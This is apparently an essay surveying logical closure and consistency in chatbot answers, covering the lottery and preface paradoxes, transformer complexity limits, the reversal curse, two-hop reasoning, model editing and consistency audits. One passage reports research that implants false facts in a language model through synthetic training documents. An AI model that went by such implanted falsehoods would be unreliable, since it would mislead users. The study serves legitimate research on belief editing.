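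Errors need not be independent. A model that learned ten facts about a clinic from the same old leaflet may get all ten wrong together. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one of several answers is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate risks. For two answers, it equals that sum minus the chance that both are wrong. So if n answers each have a 1% risk of error, the probability that all are right is at least 1 − 0.01n (or 0, once that figure goes negative). Anything that follows logically from them is at least that probable.

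| Number of answers | Probability that all are right if errors are independent | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.90 |
| 69 | 0.4998 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0 |

The worst case occurs when no two errors ever coincide. In a lottery with 100 tickets, for example, each statement that a particular ticket will lose has a probability of 0.99, but exactly one of these statements is false, so they cannot all be true.

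This arithmetic justifies a specific limit on the number of premises in bounded closure. If a conclusion needs a probability of at least 0.95 and each premise has a 1% risk of error, any conclusion that follows from up to five premises meets the requirement. Independence would not raise the limit in this case, since the probability that six independent answers are all right is only 0.941.

The limit depends on the number of premises, not on the number of steps. In the prescription example, the conclusion that someone who comes at 6 pm must wait until Monday used all four of the chatbot's statements and took four steps, so a limit of two steps excluded it. With a 1% risk of error for each statement, its probability is at least 0.96, so the chatbot is committed to it. The conclusion about lamp 100 depends on 100 claims, and its guaranteed minimum probability is zero. A conclusion drawn from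 a single answer is at least as probable as that answer, however long the proof, provided that every step is valid.

A conclusion that rests on five answers may carry a 5% risk of error. That risk stays the same when the model states the conclusion, so anyone who uses it as a premise has to count the full risk. Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, comparing it to the compression of a digital image. Each use loses a limited amount, so people can use the rule in moderation if they start from premises well above the threshold. New information is more dangerous because it can lower a conclusion's probability from nearly 1 to 0 in one step, as when someone announces the winning lottery number.

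The threshold also has to suit the decision. The woman with the ulcer combined two answers to conclude that she should avoid a cold remedy. If each answer carries a 1% risk of error, her conclusion is at least 98% probable, which may fall short of a threshold of 0.99. She should still avoid the remedy, because she loses little by skipping it. If two answers had implied that the remedy was safe for her, a 2% risk of error might have been too high.

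### The preface and a model that admits mistakes

The lottery paradox casts doubt on the conjunction rule, and a second paradox on the demand for consistency. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes, and writes in the preface, that the new one contains at least one. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

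In 1965, Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, and that the author would have to change something to make the set rational. By 2012, Makinson was willing to say that keeping an inconsistent set can be rational, because the alternatives may be worse. The author could delete the admission of error, which would be overconfident. He could delete statements until no serious danger of error remained, which would leave a very short book. Or he could keep checking for as long as the effort was worthwhile.

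A chatbot can be in the author's position. If it gives 1,000 answers, each independently 99% likely to be right, it should expect about ten mistakes. If it then adds that at least one answer is wrong, that statement has a probability of about 0.99996, higher than that of any single answer. The 1,001 statements cannot all be true, even though the chatbot may be well calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 99% are right.

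Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and then admits that at least one of them is wrong. It would fail a requirement that everything it says be jointly consistent, because the answers and the admission can't all be true. The easiest way to pass would be to drop the admission. The chatbot could also pass by claiming that all its answers were right, although that claim would almost certainly be false. A vaguer admission, such as "I sometimes make mistakes", would be consistent with the answers, since they might all be right. The other remedies are harder. To be 95% sure of having made no mistake, the chatbot would have to cut its 1,000 answers to five or reduce its error rate to about one in 20,000.

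Full classical closure would commit the model to every statement, because its 1,000 answers and its admission that at least one of them is wrong are jointly inconsistent, and inconsistent statements classically imply everything. Kyburg's rule avoids this, since nobody should accept the conjunction of all 1,001 statements. If the only conflict is between the admission and the complete list of answers, no argument from just five of the statements can produce a contradiction.

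The preface does not excuse the clinic contradiction. If several answers can't all be true, the probability that they are all right is zero, so their separate risks of error must add up to at least 1. With three answers, at least one must have a one-in-three chance or more of being wrong, so a chatbot that contradicts itself in three answers should have qualified at least one of them. If every answer is at least 95% probable, a contradiction needs at least 20 answers, and if every answer is at least 99% probable, it needs at least 100. The inconsistent set of 100 lamp claims exactly meets that second minimum. Makinson suggests tolerating a known inconsistency only when even the smallest inconsistent group of statements is large and removing the inconsistency would have serious drawbacks. He sees no principled cut-off for how large the group must be, but the arithmetic gives a minimum size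 for any given probability threshold.

### Levi's reply

The lottery and preface paradoxes both rest on the idea that belief is high probability, which Levi rejected. In his view, deciding whether to accept a claim means weighing the risk of error against the value of the information. Once accepted, the claim joins the person's full beliefs, which all have a probability of 1 and so can be combined without added risk. Olsson thinks Levi's treatment of the lottery works very well on its own, but argues that, combined with Levi's view of knowledge, it implies that people can know their own ticket will lose.

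Sharon and Spectre (2013) describe a similar choice about knowledge in *Epistemic closure under deductive inference*. Because uncertainty accumulates across premises, either people can extend their knowledge only by inference from single premises, or known premises must be free of uncertainty. Kyburg's view of acceptance resembles the first option, and Levi's view of full belief resembles the second.

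Full belief can be false, and it can make further checking seem pointless. Olsson repeats Levi's example of American leaders before the invasion of Iraq, who presumably had no doubt that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction and so saw no point in further inspections. They later changed their minds. According to Levi, people can be certain of what they now believe while accepting that they may revise it.

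Levi would say that a preface writer who argues from his past mistakes undermines his own argument. To judge that his earlier books contained errors, the writer has to rely on his current beliefs, and if those are unreliable, he has no reason to trust that judgment. Olsson quotes Levi asking what entitles anyone to pick out this belief as true while insisting that the rest contain errors.

The author can answer that he has better evidence for some beliefs than for others. Reviewers showed him the earlier mistakes, but nobody has yet checked the new book. The answer is even stronger for a model. If a developer compares 1,000 of its answers with reliable records and finds ten mistakes, the evidence of error comes from the records and does not depend on the model's other answers. Levi took from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce the principle that doubt needs a positive reason, and a measured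 error rate gives such a reason.

A model that accounted for this error rate could not fully commit to all its answers. It would have to qualify most of them, so its closed set of commitments would contain the error rate but few of the facts people had asked about. Makinson reports a similar objection from Kyburg, who said in 1963 that requiring utter certainty would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

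### Thorn's argument against closure

Someone who requires a high probability for belief, but not certainty, can still accept closure. Thorn once argued otherwise, and explains in *Against Deductive Closure* why that argument fails. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb found a way to choose a closed set of beliefs in which every member's probability is above a threshold lower than 1. The strongest belief in the set, which implies all the others, must remain more likely than not whatever else one learns that is consistent with it. In other words, even the least likely way for the belief to be true must be more probable than the belief being false.

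The rule has strange results for a list of answers. With 68 independent answers at 99% each, it permits the belief that all of them are right, which has a probability of 0.505. With 69, the probability falls below one half and the rule forbids that belief. It also forbids the belief that at most one of the 69 is wrong, although this is 85% probable, because the chance that one particular answer is the only mistake is about 0.005, well below the 0.15 chance of two or more mistakes. The strongest belief it permits is that at least two of the 69 answers are right. These results assume a reasoner who distinguishes every combination of right and wrong answers. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how people divide up the possibilities, so someone who asks only whether the first answer is right may believe that it is.

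Leitgeb's theory shows that closure and high probability are compatible, so Thorn needs another argument. Adapted to chatbots, the argument compares three perfect reasoners that believe nothing with a probability below 0.95. The first has evidence only about a clinic, and the second has evidence only about local buses. For each of these two, the conjunction of everything it believes has a probability of exactly 0.95. The third has the evidence of both and treats the two subjects as independent. It seems reasonable for the third to believe what the first believes about the clinic and what the second believes about the buses. Closure would then require it to believe both together, but their joint probability is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which is below its threshold.

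The argument relies on what Thorn calls the Relevant Factors Principle: whether a belief is rational depends only on the evidence relevant to it, how the believer formed it, the practical situation, the subject matter, the social context and how cautious the believer is. These factors are all the same for the first and third reasoners' beliefs about the clinic. Declining to put a number on the combined claim would not give the third reasoner grounds for thinking the claim at least 95% probable.

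Thorn admits that the argument is not decisive, because a defender of closure can reject the principle and accept that what a chatbot may believe about a clinic can depend on how much it knows about buses. A developer who added a bus timetable to the chatbot's evidence might then have to make it less willing to say when the clinic closes, though nothing about the clinic had changed. This is hard to accept for systems that answer questions on almost every subject. Levi avoids the problem by requiring certainty for belief, since claims that each have probability 1 still have probability 1 when combined. Thorn considers this requirement extreme and thinks it misrepresents what people mean by "belief".

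### What a plain "yes" expresses

When a patient asks whether the clinic closes at 5 pm on Fridays and the model replies "yes", the reply could express full belief or only that this is likely. If it expresses full belief, the model is committed to everything that follows from all its unhedged answers together, and it contradicts itself if it also says that one of them is wrong. To speak accurately, it would have to say "yes" only when it sees no serious possibility of error, and "probably" otherwise. The patient could then combine any number of unhedged answers, but she would get far fewer of them.

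If a model's "yes" means that the answer is likely, the number of answers a user can safely combine depends on how likely each one is. To reach a conclusion that is at least 95% probable, she can safely use five answers that are each 99% probable, but only one that is 95% probable. Finding out what probability a model gives an answer is a separate problem, but nobody can work out the limit without some figure.

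A third possibility is that a model forced to choose between yes and no may say "yes" to anything more likely than not. Suppose it gives "birds have wings" and "a blackbird is a bird" a probability of 0.6 each, and "blackbirds have wings" only 0.2. These figures are unrealistic for blackbirds but possible for an obscure subject, and they are consistent with the laws of probability. The more probable answers are then yes, yes and no, which contradict one another. Ward and colleagues scored only yes and no in their sets of three, so a contradiction in such a test may come from the forced choice rather than from bad reasoning.

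The likely-answer reading suits a general-purpose chatbot better, because it answers so many questions that some of its plain answers are bound to be wrong. On that reading, "I don't know" can be the right reply to a question whose answer depends on 100 earlier statements, even if the model has worked out what they imply. The answer to the question about 6 pm on 3 July depends on only two statements. If each is 99% likely to be right, the conclusion is at least 98% likely to be right, so the risk of error does not justify failing to draw it.

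## What inference a transformer can carry out and whether training can add more

A chatbot may fail to draw a conclusion because it cannot carry out the inference. That would be a better excuse than the small risk of error in combining two answers, but whether it holds depends on how hard the inference is.

### How hard it is to find out what follows

A truth table can always show whether a statement follows from others when all of them use only "and", "or", "not" and "if". The table lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, and the conclusion follows if it is true in every row where all the premises are true. One example, from a University of Miami page on logic, is whether "p and q" follows from "if p then q" and "p or q". It doesn't, because when p is false and q is true, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. A table for n basic statements has 2^n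 rows, so this example needs four.

Cherniak used this growth to argue that only feasible inferences matter. The truth table for 138 independent beliefs has about 3.5 × 10^41 rows, and a busy chatbot makes that many separate claims in minutes. In *Minimal Rationality*, he imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton. It could not finish the table in 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe.

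Programs that avoid writing out the whole table do far better, and engineers routinely use them on problems with many thousands of basic statements. But no known method is fast on every problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, because entailment of this kind is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a short counterexample can refute a wrong "yes", as one row of the table does here. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a method that was always fast for entailment would yield fast methods for every other problem in the class. This concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so a typical list of a chatbot's answers may still be easy.

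If-then rules are much easier. A reasoner starts with the known facts, finds a rule whose conditions are all among them, adds its result, and repeats until no rule adds anything. Each rule has to be applied only once, so 1,000 rules take at most 1,000 applications. The chatbot's four statements about the prescription desk can be handled this way. Reasoning becomes hard again when the facts include alternatives, such as "Dr Shah or Dr Lee is on duty". A reasoner may have to consider each case, and 20 such alternatives make more than a million combinations. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* presents a logic meant to handle some of them with a reasonable amount of computation. It describes most earlier attempts at general deduction as either too limited to be practical or liable to "fall off the computational cliff".

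### What a single forward pass can do

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text simultaneously collect information from other positions and then process it. A longer question adds positions but not layers, so all the computation in one forward pass must fit into the same number of sequential steps.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems that compare transformers with circuits of simple gates. Each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or whether most of its inputs are true. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Under the usual assumptions, a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0.

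This limit depends little on the number of steps in a proof. In the lamp example, reaching lamp 100 step by step takes 99 steps, but a circuit can count the "opposite" claims all at once and check whether their number is even, so the problem is in TC0 for any number of lamps. One-way rules seem to offer no such shortcut. For example, a clinic might have a long, jumbled list of rules such as "if the nurse is ill, the clinic closes" and "if the clinic closes, the desk closes". Working out whether the nurse's illness would delay a certain parcel is like looking for a route through a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, say that no standard transformer can always solve this kind of problem immediately, unless TC0 is larger than most experts think. The same is true of rules with several conditions each, although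 an ordinary computer handles those easily.

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit on rounds, since a model can apply one rule, write down the result and use it in the next forward pass. The gain depends on how much the model writes. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the input, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most a fixed power of n steps. Softmax attention, the usual kind, gives some weight to every position that the current one can see, while averaging attention divides the weight equally among the positions that score highest.

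| Reasoning written before the answer | What the model can decide | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax or averaging attention; about log n bits per number |
| None | Only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the "most of its inputs" gates | Softmax or averaging attention; a fixed number of bits |
| About log n tokens | Still only problems in TC0 | Softmax attention; about log n bits |
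| About n tokens | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can decide, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps | Averaging attention; about log n bits |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Averaging attention; about log n bits |

To prove what the models in the last two rows can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume two small changes to the standard design. Each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself, and each part of a layer can select some of its input before rescaling it. They placed models with about log n tokens of reasoning in a class somewhat larger than TC0, and later work narrowed this to TC0.

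For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, roughly a sentence of reasoning, which in theory adds almost nothing. Finding a route through one-way rules takes about n² tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, or a million for this input, and they think chains that long are probably impractical for large models. Even the chains in the last row don't achieve full logical closure. Entailment with "and", "or" and "not" is coNP-complete, so no chain bounded by a fixed power of n can always decide it unless P = NP.

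The theorems don't establish that any particular model will fail. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P. The results also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas real context windows are finite. And they concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. The clinic question takes only two steps, which a single forward pass can easily handle, so if a model fails on it, the cause must be something other than these limits.

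### Facts that a model has learned but cannot combine

Some models have failed at single-step inferences. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on sets of 30 invented facts, each worded 30 ways. Some facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others put the description first. When a question followed the trained order, the largest model gave the exact answer 50.0% of the time for name-first facts and 96.7% for description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1% respectively, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

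When asked about real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. Yet it could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, a 2026 study of models trained on controlled data, also concludes that the models understand inverse relations and that the failures come from the order in which they learned the words.

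*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that reversing "A is B" to "B is A" may produce a claim that the original doesn't support. For example, "Dr Shah is a doctor at the Mill Street clinic" doesn't imply that the doctor at the Mill Street clinic is Dr Shah, since there may be several. A model's failure to answer the reversed question is therefore a closure gap only if the original fact implies the answer.

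Whether a model can draw a conclusion from two learned facts is harder to test, because it may have read the conclusion somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts in a pair never appeared together in the training text. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), to teach the models how to connect facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts in training and then had to answer the combined question.

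Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts. They did well on new questions combining those facts when they could reason in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The order in which a network stores facts across its layers may contribute to this failure but does not fully explain it. The network has to identify Hay as Russ's wife before it can look up her birthplace, so the fact about the marriage must be in an earlier layer. That order would occur by luck about half the time, and Llama 3 8B still failed when the researchers forced the facts into it. They suspect that the model's internal representation of Hay as the answer to one question is unsuitable as the starting point for another. Writing "Hay" down solves this because the name then enters the next forward pass as ordinary input.

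In other conditions, Llama 3 8B could combine some invented facts without writing out any reasoning, if the facts had appeared in the same training document or were together in the prompt. It could also connect an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the combined question only about 20% of the time, whereas a perfect reasoner with the same knowledge would have scored about 65%.

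Putting the premises in the prompt doesn't always help either. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models that could combine "Socrates is human" with "all humans are mortal" tended to guess at random when irrelevant premises were added. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models with up to 8 billion weights. The models read three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then had to give someone's birth year. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text came before the facts.

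None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between answering immediately and answering after written reasoning might be shrinking as models grow, though larger models may also have memorised more of the answers. When the rules and facts are in the prompt, current models can do much better, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on most of Belardinelli and colleagues' items. Current chatbots also often reason in writing before they answer. A model that answers "I don't know" about 6 pm on 3 July may do so because it skipped that step.

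These results are awkward for a version of bounded closure that limits the number of inference steps. A transformer may fail to reverse a sentence, which takes one step, although a single forward pass could in principle find the state of lamp 100, which is 99 steps away. Kaplan and Schubert expected that the inferences a believer makes automatically would depend on how its mechanism works, and that no simple rule about the meanings of sentences would describe them.

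### Whether a changed fact changes its consequences

If a model's commitments were closed, teaching it a new fact would also change its answers to every question that depended on that fact. For example, a model corrected in 2023 to name Rishi Sunak rather than Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister should also have changed its answer about who was married to the prime minister. That year, Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test for such consequences, called RippleEdits, and found that the model-editing methods of the time often changed the target fact but not the related answers. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues compared edited models with an ideal reasoner that updates all its probabilities together, and found that the models fell well short of it.

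Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, gave Llama-2-7B between 10 and 1,000 new facts and asked questions that required combining a new fact with other knowledge. After ordinary training on the new facts, the model answered between 0.7% and 9.0% of the questions correctly. MEMIT, which alters selected weights directly, scored 11.1% after 10 edits and 0.6% after 1,000. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes editing methods that change the answer to a question but not the answer to its reverse.

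Longer and more varied training text works much better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F). For each fact, a model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. They compared this training with putting a persuasive instruction in the prompt and with changing the weights directly.

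Some of their tests required the model to use the fact without being asked about it. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, explain the safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Direct changes to the weights rarely affected such answers, but training on documents usually did. A model that had learned a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

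The documents drew on a long description of the imagined world, which included some of the fact's implications, so in some answers the model may have repeated a consequence it had read. The estimates about planets and oven maintenance are better evidence that it inferred something itself, although the study wasn't designed to distinguish inference from repetition.

The spread was also uneven. The model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could call the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Closure doesn't determine what else such a model should believe. Under an inverse cube law, the Earth's year might have a different length, or some unknown mechanism might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues wrote detailed background stories partly to settle such questions. Implanting only the bare fact leaves open which of its other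 beliefs the model should give up.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

Training text can make a model inconsistent even when every author in it is consistent. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson showed this in 2022 with small T5 models, an early type of transformer, which they trained on text by simulated authors. The models tended to adopt whatever most authors said about each sentence. Suppose that three authors write about the clinic:

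| | The clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday | 3 July is a Friday | The clinic is open at 6 pm on 3 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second author | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third author | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each author's views are consistent, but the views held by the majority together form the original clinic contradiction. Betz and Richardson then had the models draw inferences from their own judgments and trained them on the results, which made the models' judgments less inconsistent.

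Akyürek and colleagues applied a similar idea to Llama-2-7B, a much larger model. They call a model coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability are compatible, and complete if it also gives high probability to whatever such a statement implies. They say that a model with both properties is closed under deduction. As they define completeness, it covers only what follows from one probable statement at a time, which is the kind of closure that Kyburg accepted too. Their method, Deductive Closure Training, has three steps:

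1. Take a starting statement, either from a trusted source or from the model itself, and ask the model to write statements that it implies and statements that contradict it.
2. Ask the model how probable each statement is, and choose the most probable way of marking them true or false. If the starting statement is true, everything it implies must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false.
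3. Train the model on the statements marked true.

Suppose the starting statement is "the clinic opens on Sundays", and the model assigns it a probability of 0.6. The model labels this statement as implying "the clinic opens at weekends", to which it assigns 0.3, and as contradicting "the clinic is closed all weekend", to which it assigns 0.7. If the starting statement is true, the only permitted marking scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is false, the best marking scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196. The method therefore rejects the starting statement, although the model rated it more likely true than false.

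When the model generated the starting statements itself, its accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Out of 250 pairs of conflicting claims, the share it labeled both true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Its accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3% on one set of reversed questions about parents and children, but only to 10.7% and 15.7% on two other sets of reversals. On the questions that combined a new fact with other knowledge, the best version scored 41.7% after 10 edits, but no version scored above 15.4% after 1,000.

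The model probably did not learn to draw inferences it hadn't practised. In the reversal tests, it wrote out implications of the facts being tested, so it may have trained on many of the answers. The improvement on factual claims did extend to claims outside the training set. But training only on the model's most probable starting statements, without any implications, raised accuracy to 80.0%, and the difference from 83.5% is within the variation between runs. The method also goes only one layer deep, and its second step compares each new statement only with the starting statement. It would miss the original clinic contradiction because any two of the three answers are compatible.

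Later work confirms that writing out conclusions for training helps. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested models on reversals and on syllogisms such as "all X include Y, all Y include Z, so all X include Z". Models did better when the premises were in the prompt than when they had been trained on them. Trained models improved when the training text also included inferences that a model had made from its prompt. The paper suggests that after ordinary training, models got some syllogisms right by word association, which also leads to invalid conclusions when "all" becomes "some".

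To improve performance on reversals, developers can include both orders in the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversals. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used different training data to raise a one-billion-weight model's accuracy from near zero to 50%.

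No developer can prepare every conclusion in this way. A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and any of them might have a consequence that matters to someone. Training the model to combine facts would take less work. Some models have learned to do this without writing out their reasoning, but *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that they can do so only with lots of training data. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains a model to reason through internal states, and on two-step questions the model did about as well as one that wrote out its reasoning. For most products, letting the model write out its reasoning is simpler.

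### Whether a model can owe what it cannot compute

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. No machine can list infinitely many consequences, and probably none can quickly decide every question about what follows. On this view, then, a model can't have a duty to answer correctly whenever someone asks about a consequence of what it has said. Levi can still call the consequence a commitment, because he holds that failing to live up to a commitment doesn't cancel it. But it is hard to see how anyone could blame the model if it could not have done better.

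A defender of closure can weaken the requirement so that the model must accept a consequence, or take back one of its premises, only once someone points the consequence out. A model can often do this even when it could not have found the consequence itself, because checking a proof is much easier than discovering one. For example, a model that has described a network of 1,000 rules may not be able to find the route from the nurse's illness to the late parcel. If a patient lists the rules along the route, the model only has to check one link at a time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's models could often do this kind of checking on the faulty steps in their own proofs.

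Even this duty has limits. One row of a truth table is enough to show that a conclusion doesn't follow, but there may be no short way to show that one does. Most computer scientists believe that, in any proof system, some entailments have only proofs too long for anyone to check. Nobody could point out such a consequence in a way that a model could verify, so a duty to respond wouldn't apply to it.

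The weaker duty requires too little in easy cases. The woman with the ulcer needs to know whether she can take the cold remedy, and a chatbot that waits for her to supply the argument doesn't help her, since she might not know there is one. The model can do better here, often just by writing down the two facts before answering. Cherniak's standard of feasible inference seems right for such cases, provided "feasible" covers everything the model could do with a reasonable amount of writing. Otherwise a developer could excuse a chatbot from most of its obligations by making it answer immediately.

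The argument from "ought implies can" could also excuse bad reasoning, as Konolige's theory would if used as a standard. A model that can't reverse a fact would have no duty to accept the reversed version. But someone who can't work out what follows from a premise has a reason to be careful about accepting it. A borrower who can't work out the total cost of a loan isn't to blame for bad arithmetic, but may be to blame for signing. Similarly, a clinic that knows its chatbot can't combine facts reliably can choose a better model or have the chatbot refer patients to the receptionist.

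## How consistency across a model's answers is measured

An auditor can test a clinic's chatbot for consistency without knowing which of its answers are right. It is harder to decide what each answer commits the chatbot to and how to count "I don't know".

### An audit of the clinic's chatbot

The auditor first chooses statements that bear on one another, because most facts about a clinic are unrelated and could never conflict. Researchers usually start from a pattern of inference and fill it in. Salla and colleagues constructed 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access control, with five to eight connected questions for each. Chen et al. (2026), in *LogiConBench*, used a program to produce 280,000 examples. Each *LogiConBench* example starts as a network of propositions linked by inferences, from which the program picks a list and turns it into ordinary sentences. For the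 clinic, three statements are enough:

- F: The clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday.
- D: 3 July 2026 is a Friday.
- O: The clinic is open at 6 pm on 3 July 2026.

The auditor then translates the statements into formulas for a solver, a program that searches for a way to make every formula in a set true. The solver works only on symbols, so it would accept F, D and O together unless the auditor added a rule that they cannot all be true. In adding that rule, the auditor assumes that the clinic does not reopen in the evening.

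Researchers can ask the questions in separate conversations or all in one. Separate conversations show what the weights produce without earlier answers in the context, while a single conversation shows whether the chatbot keeps to them. The choice depends on whether one attributes the answers to the weights or to a single conversation.

The auditor then turns each yes or no into a commitment, as Salla and colleagues do, and gives these commitments and the rule to the solver. An "unknown" adds no commitment. If the chatbot said yes to all three questions, the solver reports that no assignment of true and false satisfies all the formulas. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a group of formulas that conflict on their own, in this case the three answers and the rule. The core's size is worth recording because a conflict among three answers is a worse sign than one that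 takes a thousand answers to produce, as in the preface paradox.

To find closure gaps, the auditor runs the solver twice more for each "unknown", once with the statement added to the commitments and once with its negation added. If only one of these sets can be true, the model's other answers imply either the statement or its negation, so the "unknown" is a closure gap.

Three questions with three possible answers give 27 combinations:

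| Answers about F, D and O | Contradiction? | Closure gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Yes | No |
| Yes, yes, unknown | No | Yes, because O must be false |
| Yes, unknown, yes | No | Yes, because D must be false |
| Unknown, yes, yes | No | Yes, because F must be false |
| The other 23 combinations | No | No |

Someone who takes the finite view and asks only for consistency would pass 26 of the 27, while a defender of full closure would pass 23. Both would pass a chatbot that answered "unknown" three times, since it has made no claims that could imply anything else. The audit therefore needs a third score for coverage, the share of questions answered yes or no.

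Passing is easy even for a chatbot that never abstains. If it can answer only yes or no, seven of the eight combinations are consistent, so a chatbot that answered by tossing a coin would pass 87.5% of the time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by calculating how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves: (score − chance) / (1 − chance). The paper applies the formula to probabilities, but it also works for pass rates. A chatbot that passed 90% of tests like the clinic's would get (0.90 − 0.875) / 0.125 = 0.2.

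The failure rate also depends on which tests are counted. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests, each asking a chatbot about two premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The chatbot affirms both premises in 40 tests and denies the conclusion in 10 of those 40. Its failure rate is 10% of all the tests, but 25% of the tests in which it affirmed both premises and so could contradict itself by denying the conclusion.

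### Where the finite and closed views give different scores

A model that affirms the Friday hours and the date, and then says the clinic is open at 6 pm, has contradicted itself on either view. The three statements it has made can't all be true, even if no consequences are added to them. A philosopher who holds speakers only to what they have said, and expects it to be consistent, can therefore object as strongly as Levi. The two views differ only over the answer "I don't know", so evidence that models deny what follows from their statements doesn't support full closure over the finite view.

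*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* introduces ECF-Bench, a collection of 3,200 test suites that cover simple logic, categories and chains of inference. Researchers ask a model about the premises in separate queries and count a failure when it affirms the premises but denies the conclusion. The test therefore measures contradictions, although the title refers to closure. Seven models failed at rates from 17% to 58%, depending on the depth and structure of the reasoning. Having the models write out their reasoning reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The abstract doesn't state how the test scores abstentions. If only denials count, a model could score perfectly by answering "I don't know" about every conclusion.

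Two remedies roughly halved the failure rate for the best models, with GPT-4's falling from 18.7% to 9.1%. One repeats the queries and looks for agreement among the answers. The other restates the premises in the prompt before asking about the conclusion, so the model only has to combine them.

*When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on formal records of categories and values and found the opposite pattern. Of the model's 101 errors on one set of questions, 99 were answers of "unknown" where the record implied "no", and none confused yes with no. The mistake is like reading that a patient is 70 and then saying it is unknown whether she is under 65. If the model accepts the record, the closure view counts each of the 99 answers as a failure to honour a commitment, while on the finite view they contradict nothing. GLM-5, Kimi-k2.5 and Minimax-2.7 did not show this tendency, although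 the comparison between models was not controlled.

The way a test scores abstentions can determine whether a model appears to improve. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four logically related versions. In one family, the first question is whether cats are mammals, and a later one is whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. A model passes a family only if all five answers are right. GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the families overall but only 50% of those with nested negations. At high reasoning effort, it passed 94% of the nested-negation families, but its overall score was still 86.6% because its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%.

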